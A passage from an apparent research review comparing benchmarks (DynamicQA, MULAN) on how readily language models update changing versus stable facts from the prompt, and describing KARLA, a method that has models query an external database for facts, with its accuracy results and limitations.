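Dhingra and colleagues' model seemed to distinguish facts that tend to change from facts that don't. If other models do too, a prompt should overturn their answer about who is chancellor more easily than their answer about where someone was born. Two benchmarks from 2024 disagree on this. DynamicQA found that changing facts were harder to update through the prompt than unchanging ones, while MULAN found that they were easier.

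The benchmarks differ in their data and their measures. DynamicQA measures how far a passage shifts the distribution of a model's answers. MULAN uses prompts that begin "Imagine that" and counts how often the model replaces an answer it had memorised. *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) reproduced both results and applied each measure to the other benchmark's data. The table shows its results for Llama 2 Chat, where a higher number means the facts were easier to update.

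| Data | Measure | Unchanging facts | Changing facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DynamicQA | Shift in answers | 6.86 | 6.61 |
| DynamicQA | Share of answers replaced | 0.443 | 0.266 |
| MULAN | Shift in answers | 5.95 | 7.12 |
| MULAN | Share of answers replaced | 0.387 | 0.524 |

For this model, the conclusion depends on the data, not the measure. Most of the other models fit the same pattern, but the original Llama 2 replaced about the same share of both kinds of fact in DynamicQA.

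MULAN's data is a better guide than DynamicQA's to facts that change, because it selects them by relation, such as who holds an office. DynamicQA counts how often people edited the fact on Wikipedia, and 1,369 of its 2,495 "changing" facts have an edit count of two, just one more than the unchanging facts. Many of those edits may have been corrections. Some of DynamicQA's relations, such as who directed a film, hardly ever change.

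Dey and colleagues still regard the question as open, partly because of their results for the Gemma 3 models. On MULAN's data, they report that changing facts were easier to update in the model with 4 billion weights but harder in those with 1 billion and 12 billion. The differences in the 1-billion and 12-billion models are tiny, however (0.687 against 0.694 and 0.437 against 0.438), so it seems fairer to say that changing facts were about as easy to update as other facts in those two models.

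Both benchmarks replace the true answer with some other name, and MULAN asks the model only to imagine that the change has happened, so neither shows how a model treats a real successor. A model may accept an imagined chancellor more readily than an imagined birthplace without storing when chancellors changed.

### Moving the facts into a database

One way to avoid errors from old answers in the weights and the prompt is to stop relying on either for facts. In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) trained models to consult a database while writing. When the model is about to state a fact, it writes a query with a subject and a relation, such as Paris and population. A program looks up the answer and inserts it into the text, and the model continues. The training loss excludes the inserted answers, so the model learns to look facts up without being trained to memorise them.

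To test updating, Crespin and colleagues took 400 people, places and other entities and gave each one the facts of another entity of the same type. Paris, for example, might receive the population and area of London. KARLA, using a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, answered 96.1% of 1,072 questions according to the new database. It had been trained once, on about 33,000 generated paragraphs, and needs no further training when the facts change. Models that learned the new facts by LoRA fine-tuning needed hundreds of update steps to approach acceptable accuracy.

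A third method put all the new facts about the entity in the prompt of the same Qwen3 model, which answered 87.3% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy was only 77.8% for the most popular quarter of the entities, compared with 89% to 93% for the rest. The prompt contained no old version, so the competing answers must have come from the model's weights. This supports the familiarity explanation of the Paris and Harare errors. KARLA's accuracy was about 96% even for the most popular entities, perhaps because the program inserts the answer where the model would otherwise have written its own.

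One edit to an external database replaces a fact everywhere, and nobody has to train the old answer out of the model's weights. But KARLA's queries contain no date, and if several answers match, the program picks one at random. If the database listed Merkel, Scholz and Merz as heads of the German government, KARLA could return any of them. The database's maintainers could delete the former chancellors, which would lose the history, or store a period with each fact, as the external graph in TEMPLE-MQA does. The model's queries would then have to specify the right period.

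Deleting a fact may not remove it from the answers either. When the database returns nothing, KARLA falls back on the model's weights. If someone deleted the entry for Scholz before adding one for Merz, the model could still name Scholz.

The model also has to recognise when it needs a fact and choose the right relation to look up. Most of KARLA's remaining errors came from choosing the wrong relation or confusing entities. Crespin and colleagues tested open questions and short biographies, but not whether the model can judge a proposed answer. To reject Scholz as the present chancellor, the model would have to look up the current holder and compare the names, even though the question already supplies a name. Questions that need several lookups in a row, such as who chairs the present chancellor's party, remain future work.
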